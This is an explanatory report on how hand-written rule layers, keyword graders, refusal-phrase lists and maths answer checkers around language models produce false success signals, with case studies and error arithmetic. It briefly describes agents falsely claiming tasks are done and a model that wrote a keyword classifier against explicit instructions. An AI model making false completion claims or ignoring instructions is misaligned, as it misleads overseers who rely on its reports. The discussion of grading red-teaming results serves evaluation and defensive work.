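# Hand-written rule layers around language models as a source of false success signals

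## What a rule layer is and how it can report a false success

A rule layer is the hand-written code around a language model that extracts, checks, overrides or labels the model's output. Language models return text, but most programs that call them need something narrower, such as a category, a number or a decision to stop. Programmers get this from the text using regular expressions (patterns that match strings of characters, or "regexes"), keyword lists, parsers that pull an answer out of a paragraph, test scripts and checks that a task is complete. The result is a verdict that labels one output, or a whole run of an agent (a model that works through a task by calling tools), usually as a success or a failure.

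A false success signal is a verdict of success on work that did not achieve the intended outcome, and a false rejection is a verdict of failure on correct work. Either error can come from a few lines of ordinary code, which remain when the model is replaced.

### One output, step by step

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) describes a grader of mathematical answers as a program that extracts a piece of text, normalises it and compares it with a reference. Rule layers in products follow much the same sequence, often with an override after the comparison, and then pass on the verdict.

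*Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides* is a small worked example from Temporal, a company whose software keeps multi-step programs running through failures. The code recipe, last updated in August 2026, moderates messages from users. A model labels each message as safe, review or block, and fixed rules can then override that label. One of the two sample messages praises a product and gives an email address for a special deal.

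The program has to extract the model's answer from its reply. The recipe forces the model to answer through a single tool call with fixed fields, so the classification and the reasoning arrive as a structured record. Without such a tool call, a rule layer has to search free text for the answer, for example by looking for the last number in a paragraph.

Normalisation converts the extracted value to a standard form. Values from fixed fields need little normalisation, but a program that compares strings must strip spaces, make capitalisation consistent and recognise that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, gives the example of 1/2 and 0.5.

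In the matching step that follows, Temporal's rules scan the user's message, not the model's classification, for banned keywords, phone numbers and email addresses. The sample message contains an email address, so a rule fires.

If a rule fires and the model chose a verdict milder than "block", the override function changes the verdict to "block". Otherwise, the model's verdict stands. In the sample run, the model classified the message as "safe" because it looked promotional but harmless, and the function changed the verdict to "block". The output record contains the new label, a flag for the override, the rule's reason and, in brackets, the model's original label and reasoning. A script prints this record, and the recipe also suggests sending overrides to an audit log and "review" cases to a person. The other sample message, about a pleasant hike, triggers no rule and keeps the model's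 "safe" label.

Temporal's rules can only make a verdict stricter, so they can wrongly block a harmless message but can never turn a "block" into a "safe". A failed model call raises an error and produces no verdict. A false "safe" can therefore occur only when the model wrongly answers "safe" and the message contains none of the listed patterns.

Other systems let rules loosen a verdict. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to couple language models with rules, calls one such fault a "Silent Rule Override". The example comes from the code of a comparison system built for a hackathon. A function there changed the reply of a judge (a model that decides whether an answer meets a criterion) before the system's declared rules could read it. If a pattern found the answer vague, the function changed "yes" to "no", which only makes the verdict stricter.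 But it also used the pattern to change "unclear" to either "yes" or "no", and it recorded "yes" when the model could not be reached. A network fault could therefore become an approval, and only a note in the reason text would show that this had happened. The catalogue recommends an alternative, "Fail-Safe Union", which resembles Temporal's design but goes further. Every source can only make the outcome stricter, and a source that fails to answer counts as the cautious outcome.

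### Why deployers write rules, and where verdicts go

Most accounts begin with cost and speed. Vercel, a web-hosting company that also offers a coding agent, starts with checks that use no tokens (the units of text that model providers bill for) and finish in milliseconds. Vercel says such checks could catch most of the agent failures it has seen in production. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, adds that code-based graders are objective, reproducible and easy to debug, but brittle when a valid answer does not fit the expected pattern. A learned verifier, a language model that judges correctness, costs more per check and can give different answers to the same input.

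Some deployers also don't trust the model to judge its own work. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) describes QueryProof, an agent that answers business questions from a database with a 7-billion-parameter model. Because a model of that size almost never detected ambiguous questions, QueryProof uses it only to identify which metric a phrase means and which database query computes that metric. Fixed rules make every other decision and re-validate each field the model returns.

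Some evidence suggests that this caution helps. Handschuh and colleagues report results from a hackathon agent that handled 500 synthetic invoices, 300 of which it should have refused. The model alone paid 178 of the 300, code checks alone paid 89, and a strict combination of the two paid none. The combination also held back 7 of the 200 legitimate invoices, compared with 2 for the model alone. On another set, which the team ran blind before adding later checks, the combination still paid 29 of 600, so the zero is probably due in part to those later checks. The catalogue takes these figures from the team's files without rerunning the tests. It also includes a counter-example, in which an 8-billion-parameter model scored 45% on extracting facts with a strict quotation rule and 60% without it, because the rule rejected correct values.

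Software can use a verdict to tell the user that the job is done. It can also store the verdict in a log or database, where later reports count it. A self-test in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) found that Crewroom, a program that runs a model as an agent, did both by default when a reply had no finish reason, the field that normally indicates why a model stopped writing. Crewroom displayed and stored the reply as complete, then exited with code 0, the conventional code for success.

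The remaining use is as a training reward. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on the results of an automatic checker, which typically compares a final answer with a reference answer or runs a program against tests. Gupta and Joshi trace the term to the Tülu 3 training recipe and the method's popularity to the DeepSeek-R1 model.

### Error rates, and why approvals can be mostly wrong

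To measure a checker, an evaluator needs a trusted judgement of which runs truly succeeded. Five quantities then describe the checker:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly successful runs that the checker approves. Recall is another name for it.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed runs that the checker approves. These approvals are the false success signals.
- The false negative rate is the share of successful runs that the checker rejects, or 1 − TPR.
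- Precision is the share of all approvals that are right.
- Youden's index, J, is TPR − FPR.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) equivalently writes J as 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, so it ranges from −1 to 1. A perfect checker scores 1. At 0, the checker approves good and bad work at the same rate, and below 0 it approves bad work at a higher rate than good. In training, J affects the speed and direction of learning.

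The trusted judgement depends on what the designer wants to measure. Gupta and Joshi point out that a correct answer based on flawed reasoning is a success if the designer wants correct answers, but a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) experimentally compares deliberately faulty checkers with stricter ones and notes that even the stricter ones are only a working substitute for the truth.

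Runs in which a checker returns no verdict need to be treated separately. Ray tried 80 faulty tool calls on jsonschema, a library that checks structured data against a template. It could not parse any of them, so it accepted none. The resulting false positive rate of zero doesn't show how jsonschema judges calls it can read. For this reason, Xin reports coverage, the share of inputs on which a checker returns a verdict, alongside the error rates.

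Neither TPR nor FPR answers the question that a user faces, which is how far to trust a particular approval. That depends on the base rate, the share of runs that truly succeed. Suppose a rule has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 10%, and checks 1,000 runs:

| | 30% of runs truly succeed | 5% of runs truly succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 300 | 50 |
| Successful runs that the rule approves | 285 | 47.5 |
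| Failed runs | 700 | 950 |
| Failed runs that the rule approves | 70 | 95 |
| All approvals | 355 | 142.5 |
| Share of approvals that are wrong | about 20% | about 67% |

The rule is the same in both columns, and so is its J of 0.85. Precision falls from about 80% to 33% because failed runs now vastly outnumber successful ones, and a tenth of a large number outweighs nearly all of a small one. With p for the base rate, the general formula is:

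wrong share of approvals = FPR × (1 − p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

With these error rates, half of all approvals are wrong when about 9.5% of runs succeed. If only 5% succeed, keeping wrong approvals to at most one in twenty requires cutting the FPR from 10% to roughly 0.26%. A rule that works acceptably on easy tasks can therefore be badly misleading on hard ones, even if its error rates stay the same.

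A false completion claim is an agent's statement that a task is done when it is not, whereas a false success signal comes from a checker. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls such claims "false success" and identifies them with regexes that search the closing messages of failed runs for completion phrases. A false completion claim leads to a false success signal when a checker accepts the claim as evidence that the task is done.

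### Three causes of a false success signal

A rule may test a stand-in for the goal. In an example from Anthropic's guide, a flight-booking agent ends by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the actual outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A rule that searches the closing message for "booked" can work as its programmer intended and still approve a run that booked nothing. The guide contrasts this kind of check with WebArena, a benchmark of web browser tasks, which for some tasks checks the site's backend for the order rather than relying on a confirmation page.

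Whether a rule tends to reject correct work or approve wrong work also depends on how closely its test matches the goal. Rules that match a short answer against a reference test something close to the goal, and Gupta and Joshi find that they mostly reject correct work. Rules that test a substitute property can approve wrong work. Anthropic's account of CORE-Bench includes a typical false rejection, in which a grader expected "96.124991…" and penalised "96.12". The model's score rose from 42% to 95% after researchers fixed this and other faults and used a less restrictive harness, so the rounding fault explains only part of the increase.

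A rule layer can also report a false success because of a bug, when the programmer chose a sensible test but the code does not carry it out. Xin found a bug in a grader that allows a relative error of one part in ten thousand. This allowance absorbs rounding in small numbers but grows with the answer, so the grader accepts 10,001 when the right answer is 10,000. In Xin's tests, it accepted no off-by-one answers below 10,000 and every one that it judged from 10,000 upwards. The three other graders in the audit accepted no off-by-one answers of any size. Ray lists similar mistakes, such as a grader that takes the first number anywhere in a response as the final answer.

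The last cause is approval by default, where a rule reports success because it found no problem or could not check for one. In *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, Evron (2026) examined the source code of 12 tools that use language models to find security flaws. Three of them treat any model reply that is not in a fixed format as "no vulnerability". One, ai-sast, accepts a finding only if the reply starts with "TRUE". If the model correctly identified a flaw but opened with a sentence of explanation, ai-sast would report the code as clean. The study shows that this mechanism exists but does not measure how often it hides a real flaw. Evron's remedy follows the principle that "a failure is not reported as a pass" and records unreadable replies as "not analyzed".

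Default values can also cause self-improving software to adopt a worse version of itself. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a loop in which one model rewrote the instructions for another, a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The loop kept whichever version produced ratings closest to a reference set. One rewrite replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder, so the judge returned prose without ratings, and the parser silently recorded a 3 for every item. These 3s were closer to the reference ratings than the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop promoted the broken instructions. A human audit caught the problem. Wahi stresses that every component had behaved as specified, which is why a search for ordinary bugs could miss it. In the same project, a data pipeline labelled contract clauses as compliant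 whenever their metadata lacked a particular string, even where the reviewer's comment described a violation.

A rule that runs properly and finds nothing may still offer little reassurance. *FACTWASH* (2026) presents a word-list check for AI rewrites that turn hearsay into fact, and reports that the check catches 29% of them when the hearsay is phrased in words outside its lists. Ten of the check's twelve known misses occurred because the lists lacked expressions such as "overheard" and "scuttlebutt". If a deployer assumes a rewrite is fine whenever the check flags nothing, most rewrites of hearsay in unlisted wording will pass.

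## Keyword and regex rules that judge wording instead of outcome

A keyword grader infers what happened from the wording of a text. Keyword graders are common in red teaming, where researchers try to make a language model produce harmful content and report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that work. A false success signal therefore makes a model look less safe than it is, or a defence look useless. *What Counts as Attack Success* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that researchers in 14 of them searched for refusal phrases to decide whether an attack had worked, often alongside other graders.

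### From phrases to a verdict

Many of these graders check for signs of a refusal and count everything else as a success. The rule in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) labels a response a successful attack if it does not begin with an error or a block from the provider, contains none of 30 refusal phrases and is at least 10 characters long. None of these conditions checks for harmful content. The rule costs nothing to run, so the researchers could apply it to about 215,000 responses. They report a model judge's results alongside the rule's.

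Other graders also check for signs of compliance, such as numbered steps, words from the topic of the request or output in the requested format. These clues are reasonable, since refusals often contain stock phrases and instructions often come in steps, but a model can refuse in unusual words or comply harmlessly. Wan and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a request for fake news with a joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that the story is false. Phrase matching counts this answer as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrase.

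*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compares a list of 31 refusal phrases with human labels on 200 responses from 32 models. When the list flagged a refusal, it was right 93% of the time, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models declined indirectly. A grader that treated every unflagged response as compliance would mislabel 41 of the 143 unflagged responses, or 29%.

In an experiment by Wan and colleagues, one of the researchers labelled 1,040 responses and judged 48 of them successful attacks. Phrase matching flagged 41 of those 48, along with 27 responses that the researcher had not judged successful. Its false positive rate was only 2.7%, but real successes were so rare that 40% of the successes it reported were wrong.

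### The Failure-First regrading

Failure-First, a project by Adrian Wedd that tests the safety of AI systems for robots, drew a wrong conclusion from a keyword grader in March 2026 and then published the correction. The experiment ran each of ten attack scenarios on three free models under four conditions: no defence, a one-line safety instruction, a framework of five safety rules, and a prompt that described common types of attack. This produced 120 responses.

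The keyword grader scored the responses first. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then read each one in full and judged whether it provided the harmful content. Failure-First counted full and partial compliance as success.

| Defence | Attack success, keyword grader | Attack success, model grader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 30 (50.0%) | 10 of 30 (33.3%) |
| One-line instruction | 12 of 30 (40.0%) | 2 of 30 (6.7%) |
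| Five rules | 12 of 30 (40.0%) | 1 of 30 (3.3%) |
| Attack descriptions | 9 of 30 (30.0%) | 2 of 30 (6.7%) |

The keyword grader overstated attack success by 17 percentage points without a defence and by 23 to 37 points with one, which distorted the differences between the defences. The one-line instruction cut successful attacks from 15 to 12 according to the keyword grader, but from 10 to 2 according to Haiku.

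The safety instructions changed how the models refused. Defended models often discussed the request at length and explained the danger before declining. The keyword grader treated structured, on-topic text as compliance and detected refusals by phrases such as "I cannot", so a careful refusal could look more like compliance than a curt one did. The keyword grader and Haiku disagreed on 43 responses, and in 30 of these the keyword grader recorded compliance where Haiku recorded a refusal.

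Refusals in JSON, a data format made up of named fields, caused a similar error. One scenario required an answer in a fixed format, and some defended models returned valid JSON with the "action" field set to "refuse" and a safety explanation in the other fields. The keyword grader counted the JSON itself as compliance. A parser that read the "action" field could also have found the refusal, so fixing this error would not necessarily require a language model.

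### The three withdrawn conclusions

Failure-First had concluded that simple instructions have no effect on permissive models. Its evidence was a 30-billion-parameter model whose attack success rate stayed at 80% with no defence, with the one-line instruction and with the five rules. After regrading, the three rates were 10%, 10% and 0%. The model had not been permissive, and the one-line instruction still made no measurable difference to it. Most of the overall improvement came from a 9-billion-parameter model, whose rate fell from 70% to 0% with the one-line instruction. The keyword grader had put that model's undefended rate at 50%, so it had missed at least two real successes as well as counting false ones.

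Another withdrawn conclusion was that no defence works against attacks that demand a fixed output format. The keyword grader had counted all 12 such attempts as successes. Haiku counted all three undefended attempts and one of the three defended with the attack descriptions, but none of the six defended with the one-line instruction or the five rules.

Failure-First also withdrew its claim that the attack descriptions could make a model more vulnerable to emotional manipulation. The claim was based on one response out of three, and Haiku did not count that response as a success. In a later Failure-First pilot with a model grader, attack success on one model was higher with the five rules, at 30% compared with 20%. With ten attempts per condition, the difference is one response, so it remains unclear whether such defences can backfire.

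Other work could already depend on the false results by the time of the correction. A draft legal memo on the Failure-First site uses all three conclusions to discuss when a company might be liable for deploying a defence it knows is ineffective. The memo includes a warning that the grading relied on keywords and the results were preliminary, but its argument is still based on those results.

### What the regrading can support

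The experiment was small, with ten responses for each combination of model and defence. Failure-First reports that no difference between two defences is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but its tests use the keyword counts. On the regraded counts, a Fisher exact test, which suits small samples, gives p ≈ 0.02 for the one-line instruction against no defence and p ≈ 0.006 for the five rules against no defence. Only the second result would be significant at the corrected threshold of 0.0167. However, this test treats the 30 responses in each condition as independent, although they come from the same ten scenarios and three models.

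Failure-First also compared keyword and model verdicts on 4,875 results and found that the model grader did not confirm 67% of the keyword grader's compliance verdicts. Failure-First calls this share the "over-report rate". It equals one minus the keyword grader's precision, treating the model grader's verdicts as correct. Failure-First suggests that keyword grading may inflate published attack success rates two- or threefold, but the inflation could be much smaller on a test set with more real successes.

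Misread refusals explain only part of the overcount. Failure-First breaks down a subset of 1,840 compliance verdicts, of which Haiku confirmed 20% and classed only 14% as refusals. Haiku classed another 33% as answers to harmless queries, 21% as impossible to grade, and 12% as responses that looked compliant but lacked the harmful information. A model that answers a harmless question has complied with it, so those cases point to badly chosen test questions as much as to a bad grader.

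A keyword grader can err in either direction. In another comparison, Failure-First found that regrading lowered the attack success rate of OpenAI's Codex from 84% to 42% but raised that of Anthropic's Claude from 4% to 30%. Codex had put its refusals in the requested format, so the keyword grader counted them as successful attacks, while some of Claude's apparent refusals contained part of the harmful content. Regrading reduced the ratio of Codex's attack success rate to Claude's from 21 to 1.4.

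The second grader in that comparison was a weak model with 1.5 billion parameters. When Failure-First tested it on 39 harmless cases, the model labelled 12 as full or partial compliance. Larger judges can also confuse a topic with an outcome. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on the safety of audio-language models, reports that a model judge wrongly marked 43 of 314 safe responses as unsafe because of their subject matter, and missed 3 of 186 unsafe ones. Haiku's verdicts on the 120 responses are a better estimate than the keyword counts, but no human labels confirm them.

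*Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) provides independent evidence that a keyword grader's errors can distort comparisons. It uses a fixed list of refusal phrases to compare differently trained versions of a model. The list missed between 7% and 30.5% of refusals, depending on the version, and it missed the largest share where the reported refusal rate was lowest. If two versions both refused 80% of requests, the list would report 74.4% for one and 55.6% for the other at those miss rates, a gap of 18.8 points with no difference in behaviour. The paper therefore relies on the ranking of the versions and gives little weight to the size of the gaps.

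### An override that forces success

The keyword grader was far more reliable when it reported a refusal. In one set of 1,154 results, the model grader confirmed 95% of its refusal verdicts but only 12% of its compliance verdicts. Failure-First now accepts the keyword grader's refusals and sends only its compliance verdicts to a model. This removes many false successes without running the model on every response, but it would not correct the undercount for Claude, because no second grader checks the responses labeled as refusals.

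Some keyword overrides work the other way and accept the rule's approvals without further review. Suppose an override approves any output that contains "completed successfully" and leaves the rest to a model. If the phrase appears in 8% of wrong outputs and the model approves 5% of the other wrong outputs, the final false positive rate is:

0.08 + 0.92 × 0.05 = 0.126, or 12.6%

Of every 1,000 wrong outputs, the override approves 80 and the model approves another 46, for a false positive rate of 12.6%. In general, if the pattern matches a share m of wrong outputs and the model approves a share f of the rest, the false positive rate is m + (1 − m)f. Halving the model's error rate to 2.5% would reduce the total only to 10.3%, and even a perfect model would leave it at 8%, because the total can't fall below m.

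The override's share of the 12.6% depends on what the model would have done with the matched outputs. If it would have approved 5% of those too, removing the override would lower the rate to 5%. If the phrase would have misled the model into approving half of them, the rate would fall to 8.6%.

A deployer might accept some extra false approvals to get correct work approved that the model would reject. Assume again that the model's error rates are the same whether or not the phrase appears. The override then adds 7.6 points to the false positive rate. If the model already approves 95% of correct outputs, the override can add at most 5 points to the true positive rate, so Youden's J falls. If the model approves only 80%, J rises when the phrase appears in more than 38% of correct outputs.

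The same pattern has the opposite effect if it forces a failure, as Temporal's moderation rules do. The false positive rate drops to 0.92 × 0.05 = 4.6%, but the rule also rejects any correct work that contains the phrase.

### Approval because no rule fired

A list of warning signs can work well for rejecting bad items but still be a poor way to confirm that an item is good. One developer simulated a citation checker that gave every source a starting score of 100, subtracted points for age, a suspicious web domain or conspiracy-related wording, and accepted any source that stayed above a threshold. In a first run of 100 draws from a set of genuine sources, it accepted every one, with an average score of 96.59. The run included no fabricated sources, so it did not test whether the checker would wrongly accept one.

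A second run added fabricated sources, for a total of about 48 genuine and 52 fabricated. The checker rejected 19, all of them fabricated. It accepted the other 33 fabricated sources and all the genuine ones, so about 41% of its approvals were wrong and its false positive rate was 63%. Many of the fabricated health claims passed because they contained none of the listed warning signs.

The developer wrote the fabricated sources by hand and designed the rules to catch obvious misinformation, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how the rules would perform on real citations. The mechanism is more general, because a source that starts at 100 needs no evidence in its favour to pass. The developer recommends a third label, "unresolved", for sources that the rules can neither verify nor reject.

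Language models can write rules with the same weakness. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents*, Furgale, Klingler and colleagues (2026) tested models on labelling 50 short texts as positive, negative or neutral. The prompt showed 25 of the texts, and a program variable held all 50. The instructions told the model to use its own judgement for language tasks and included the line "Don't keyword-match or regex".

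In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini wrote a keyword classifier from the 25 texts it could see and applied it to all 50. The program labelled a text positive if it contained words from only the positive list, negative if it contained words from only the negative list, and neutral otherwise. The run failed the test, which required all 50 labels to be right.

Applied to the published texts, the published rules label all 25 visible texts correctly but only 11 of the 25 hidden ones. All 14 errors are praise or complaints that the classifier calls neutral because no keyword matches. "Outstanding performance!" contains no listed word, and "Disappointing quality, very unhappy" fails to match because the list has "disappointed" but not "disappointing". Eight of the 11 correct labels are for neutral texts, where the default happened to be right. A developer who tested the classifier only on the visible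 texts, which had shaped its rules, would have measured perfect accuracy.

### When the wording is what matters

Keyword rules work much better when the question is about the wording itself. *Taxi* (2026) uses regexes to sort the steps of AI agents that review code for security flaws. The 29 categories cover the tool an agent uses, what it says it is doing and how it justifies its verdict. If an agent writes that an attacker cannot control some input, a regex can record that the agent gave this reason, but finding out whether it is true requires checking the code.

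Refusals are an intermediate case because a refusal is a statement, but models can phrase it in many ways. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that phrase matching agreed with the human consensus on 90.0% of responses, and a trained classifier on 96.3%. An audit in *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) found only four false alarms from a keyword detector in 4,500 outputs, although a language model did much of the auditing and the researchers later replaced the detector. These results are much better than the 41 missed refusals out of 94 in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, probably in part because that sample covered 32 models with different ways of declining. For agents' closing messages, regex labels have agreed with human readers more often than GPT-5's labels did. This agreement may not last if the rule is used as a training reward, because training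 can then favour the keywords themselves.

A phrase list can also catch mistakes by a learned classifier. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 34 responses from Meta's Llama-3 model that human labelers had not marked as successful attacks. Most were answers to requests about bombs or other weapons. Phrase matching correctly identified 32 of the 34 as refusals.

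## Answer checkers that compare a model's answer with a reference

An answer checker decides whether a model's answer means the same thing as a known correct answer, whereas a keyword grader has to infer success from the wording alone. Answer checkers are used mainly in mathematics, because most problems there have a single final answer. The same programs grade benchmarks and supply rewards in RLVR. Checking is difficult because one answer can be written in many ways. For example, 1/2 and 0.5 are the same number, and 90° and 0.5π are the same angle, but neither pair matches character by character.

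### From a boxed answer to a verdict

NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, part of the documentation for its NeMo Gym training software, divides answer checking into four steps. The checker extracts the answer from the response, converts the answer and the reference to comparable forms, compares them, and turns the result into a reward.

Checkers usually rely on a convention to extract the final answer. Many models put it inside `\boxed{...}`, a command from LaTeX, the markup language mathematicians use to typeset formulas. NVIDIA advises programmers to take the last box in the response, since an earlier one may hold an intermediate result, and to count braces to find where the box ends. A boxed one half is usually written `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`, and a regex that stops at the first closing brace would extract only `\frac{1`.

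A checker that looks for the answer in the wrong place can reject many correct responses. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) graded the same 4,000 responses from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B model in several ways. The prompt asked for a last line beginning "Answer:", but the model had learned in training to box its answers and often left that line out. Measured accuracy was 18.55% when the checker searched only for "Answer:" near the end of each response, and 78.15% when it searched for a boxed answer as a fallback.

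After extraction, a string matcher strips formatting from both answers and checks whether the remaining characters are identical. For example, NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* (2025), adapted from the open-source reinforcement learning library Verl, deletes spaces, dollar signs, degree signs and a list of words that includes "hours" and "minutes". It rejects `0.5` when the reference is `\frac{1}{2}` because the two strings still differ after these deletions.

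Symbolic checkers add a parsing step. Hugging Face's widely used *Math-Verify* converts each answer into an expression in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. It first tries simple equality, then tests whether numbers agree to a set precision and whether the difference between the two expressions simplifies to zero. For example, 1/2 and 0.5 match because their difference is zero. The checker Alibaba released with its Qwen-Math models also parses LaTeX.

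On the Qwen3-8B responses, replacing string comparison with Math-Verify raised the measured accuracy again, from 78.15% to 96.35%. Math-Verify accepted equivalent answers that string comparison had rejected, such as 0.5 for 1/2 and 2√2 for √8. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* attributes this gain to the comparison step, although Math-Verify also extracts answers in its own way.

In TorchRL, a reinforcement learning library from PyTorch, the reward function for maths problems uses Math-Verify if it is installed and compares plain strings if it is not. The same training code could therefore reward the answer 0.5 on one computer and reject it on another.

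Checkers can also fail to parse answers correctly. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists answers that the company's earlier SymPy-based grader mishandled. The grader could not extract anything from "100%" or from a union of two intervals, and it read the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as "0". It also rejected 0.333333 as a match for 1/3 because it did not support rounding.

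### What normalisation throws away

Matching angles in degrees and radians is difficult even for a checker that can do algebra. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives 90° and 0.5π as an example of equivalent answers that rules can miss, and reports a real case in which a rule-based verifier rejected 45° because the reference was π/4. This can happen when a checker deletes the degree sign, a common normalisation step. The answer 90° then becomes 90, while 0.5π is about 1.57, so the two are no longer equal. Programmers probably delete the sign because many references give an angle as plain "90", and the checker would otherwise reject "90°".

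Deleting text before the comparison can also make a wrong answer match. The string matcher adapted from Verl removes units, so if the reference is "3 hours", the wrong answer "3 minutes" passes because both become "3". The correct answer "180 minutes" fails because it becomes "180".

The same function keeps only the text after the last equals sign in both the answer and the reference, so any two equations that end in "= 0" would match. If the right answer is the plane 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 and the model answers x + y = 0, both reduce to "0" and the function returns a success.

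Rules for handling percentages can also make a checker accept wrong answers. ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils*, a simplified version of the Qwen-Math checker for use in training, deletes the percent sign and then accepts a number that equals the reference, 100 times the reference or a hundredth of it. This correctly matches 50% with 0.5, but it also accepts 5 when the reference is 500.

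ModelScope's extraction step also takes the last number in the text if it finds neither a box nor a phrase such as "the answer is". It treats the reference the same way, so a reference stored as plain "1/2" becomes "2". The checker would then approve a boxed 2 and reject a boxed 0.5. Storing references in boxes would avoid the problem.

### Error rates on real responses

These examples come from reading code, which shows that an error is possible but not how often it occurs. To measure that, Huang and colleagues took 1,000 problems from each of four maths datasets used for training and collected two responses to each problem. OpenAI's GPT-4o then labelled each of the 8,000 responses by whether its answer matched the reference. Two people checked 1,000 labels, including some from a fifth dataset on general science, and agreed closely with GPT-4o (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect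 agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

The researchers then compared three rule-based verifiers on responses from one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The table gives recall, the share of correct answers that each verifier approved.

| Dataset | Verl (string matching) | Qwen-Math (symbolic) | Math-Verify (symbolic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| DeepscaleR | 86% | 94% | 94% |
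| ORZ-Math | 89% | 94% | 95% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| Average of the four | 86% | 92% | 93% |
| General science | 35% | 58% | 47% |

Precision rounded to 99% or 100% in every maths test and was at least 98% in general science. So either these datasets rarely contained the units and equations that a string matcher can confuse, or the verifiers that Huang and colleagues tested handled them differently.

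Recall varied much more. Verl's string matcher averaged 86%, the paper's headline figure, which means it rejected about one correct answer in seven. The two symbolic checkers rejected about one in thirteen, so parsing LaTeX removed roughly half of the false rejections. All three did worst on Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the maths datasets. In general science, where answers are less uniform, even the best checker rejected 42% of correct answers.

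Recall also fell as the answering model became stronger. Math-Verify approved 92% of the correct answers from two DeepSeek models that reason at length, and a larger share of those from weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to stronger models solving harder problems, whose answers are more complicated and so harder to match. In one such case, the reference was the binomial coefficient C(n, 4), and a rule-based verifier rejected the model's equivalent formula, n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. If they are right, a checker that works well at the start of a project can become less accurate as the model improves, even if the checker's code stays the same.

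### Rewrites that cannot change the answer

Xin's audit of September 2026 tests checkers without labelled responses, since labelling is slow and the labels can be wrong. It starts from a reference answer and rewrites it in ways that preserve its meaning. For example, a newline after a fraction doesn't change its value, and `\dfrac` differs from `\frac` only in the size of the printed fraction. If a checker rejects one of these "certified-equivalent" rewrites, that is a false rejection. Other rewrites change the value, for instance by adding 1, and any approval of those is a false success signal.

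Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. One was Math-Verify in its default configuration, which reads LaTeX, and another was Math-Verify restricted to plain expressions. The other two were a string matcher from the DeepSeek-Math project and a cascade that tries an exact text match, then a numerical comparison, then SymPy. Xin decided which forms each checker should be able to handle and counted rejections as errors only for those forms.

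| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Accepted without synthetic answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math string matcher | 95.2% | 87.8% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 88.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 84.1% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 57.5% |

The string matcher came first, which is surprising because the symbolic checkers did much better on real responses. The scoring partly explains this. Xin did not expect the string matcher to handle set notation or unreduced fractions such as 2/4, so its failures on those forms didn't count. It rejected every answer in those forms, and if they had counted, its acceptance rate would have been about 87%.

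Math-Verify also often failed on trivial changes. Both configurations rejected `\frac{1}{2}` when a full stop or a newline followed it. Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures in the LaTeX configuration and 74.1% in the plain one. Xin concludes that the main problem is careless string handling rather than difficult mathematics, and that most of it would be easy to fix.

But those percentages depend partly on the mix of tests. About half of the equivalent rewrites changed only whitespace or punctuation. The LaTeX configuration rejected 37.2% of those rewrites and 37.5% of the ones in set notation. Set rewrites contributed few failures mainly because Xin tested only 634 of them, compared with 15,704 changes to whitespace and punctuation. Better string handling would probably not fix most of the failures for a deployer whose problems often have sets as answers.

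The two Math-Verify configurations gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the equivalent rewrites. The rewrites include 8,313 in forms that Xin did not expect the plain configuration to handle. Even if the configurations disagreed on all of these, they must also have disagreed on about 32% of the rest. Readers therefore learn little about how strict a team's grading was from a report that it "used Math-Verify".

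The cascade returned no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent rewrites because SymPy could not parse them, but it judged the rest correctly. A training program that rewards only approved answers would still treat the unparsed ones as wrong.

The audit is better evidence of which answer forms break a checker than of how many correct answers the checker rejects. These figures aren't error rates for a model in use, because models don't produce the 43 kinds of rewrite equally often, as Xin acknowledges. A model that boxes its answer may also put the full stop outside the box, where it doesn't affect the check.

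### A tolerance that grows with the answer

The cascade grader in Xin's audit accepts 10,001 when the right answer is 10,000, because it allows a difference of one part in ten thousand whenever the text of the two answers does not match.

Suppose a problem asks how many codes there are from 00000 to 99999. The right answer is 100,000, but a model that mistakenly subtracts the first code from the last will answer 99,999. The permitted error is 100,000 × 0.0001 = 10, so the checker accepts the wrong answer. If the codes run from 000 to 999, the right answer is 1,000 and the permitted error is 0.1, so the checker rejects the 999 that the same mistake produces.

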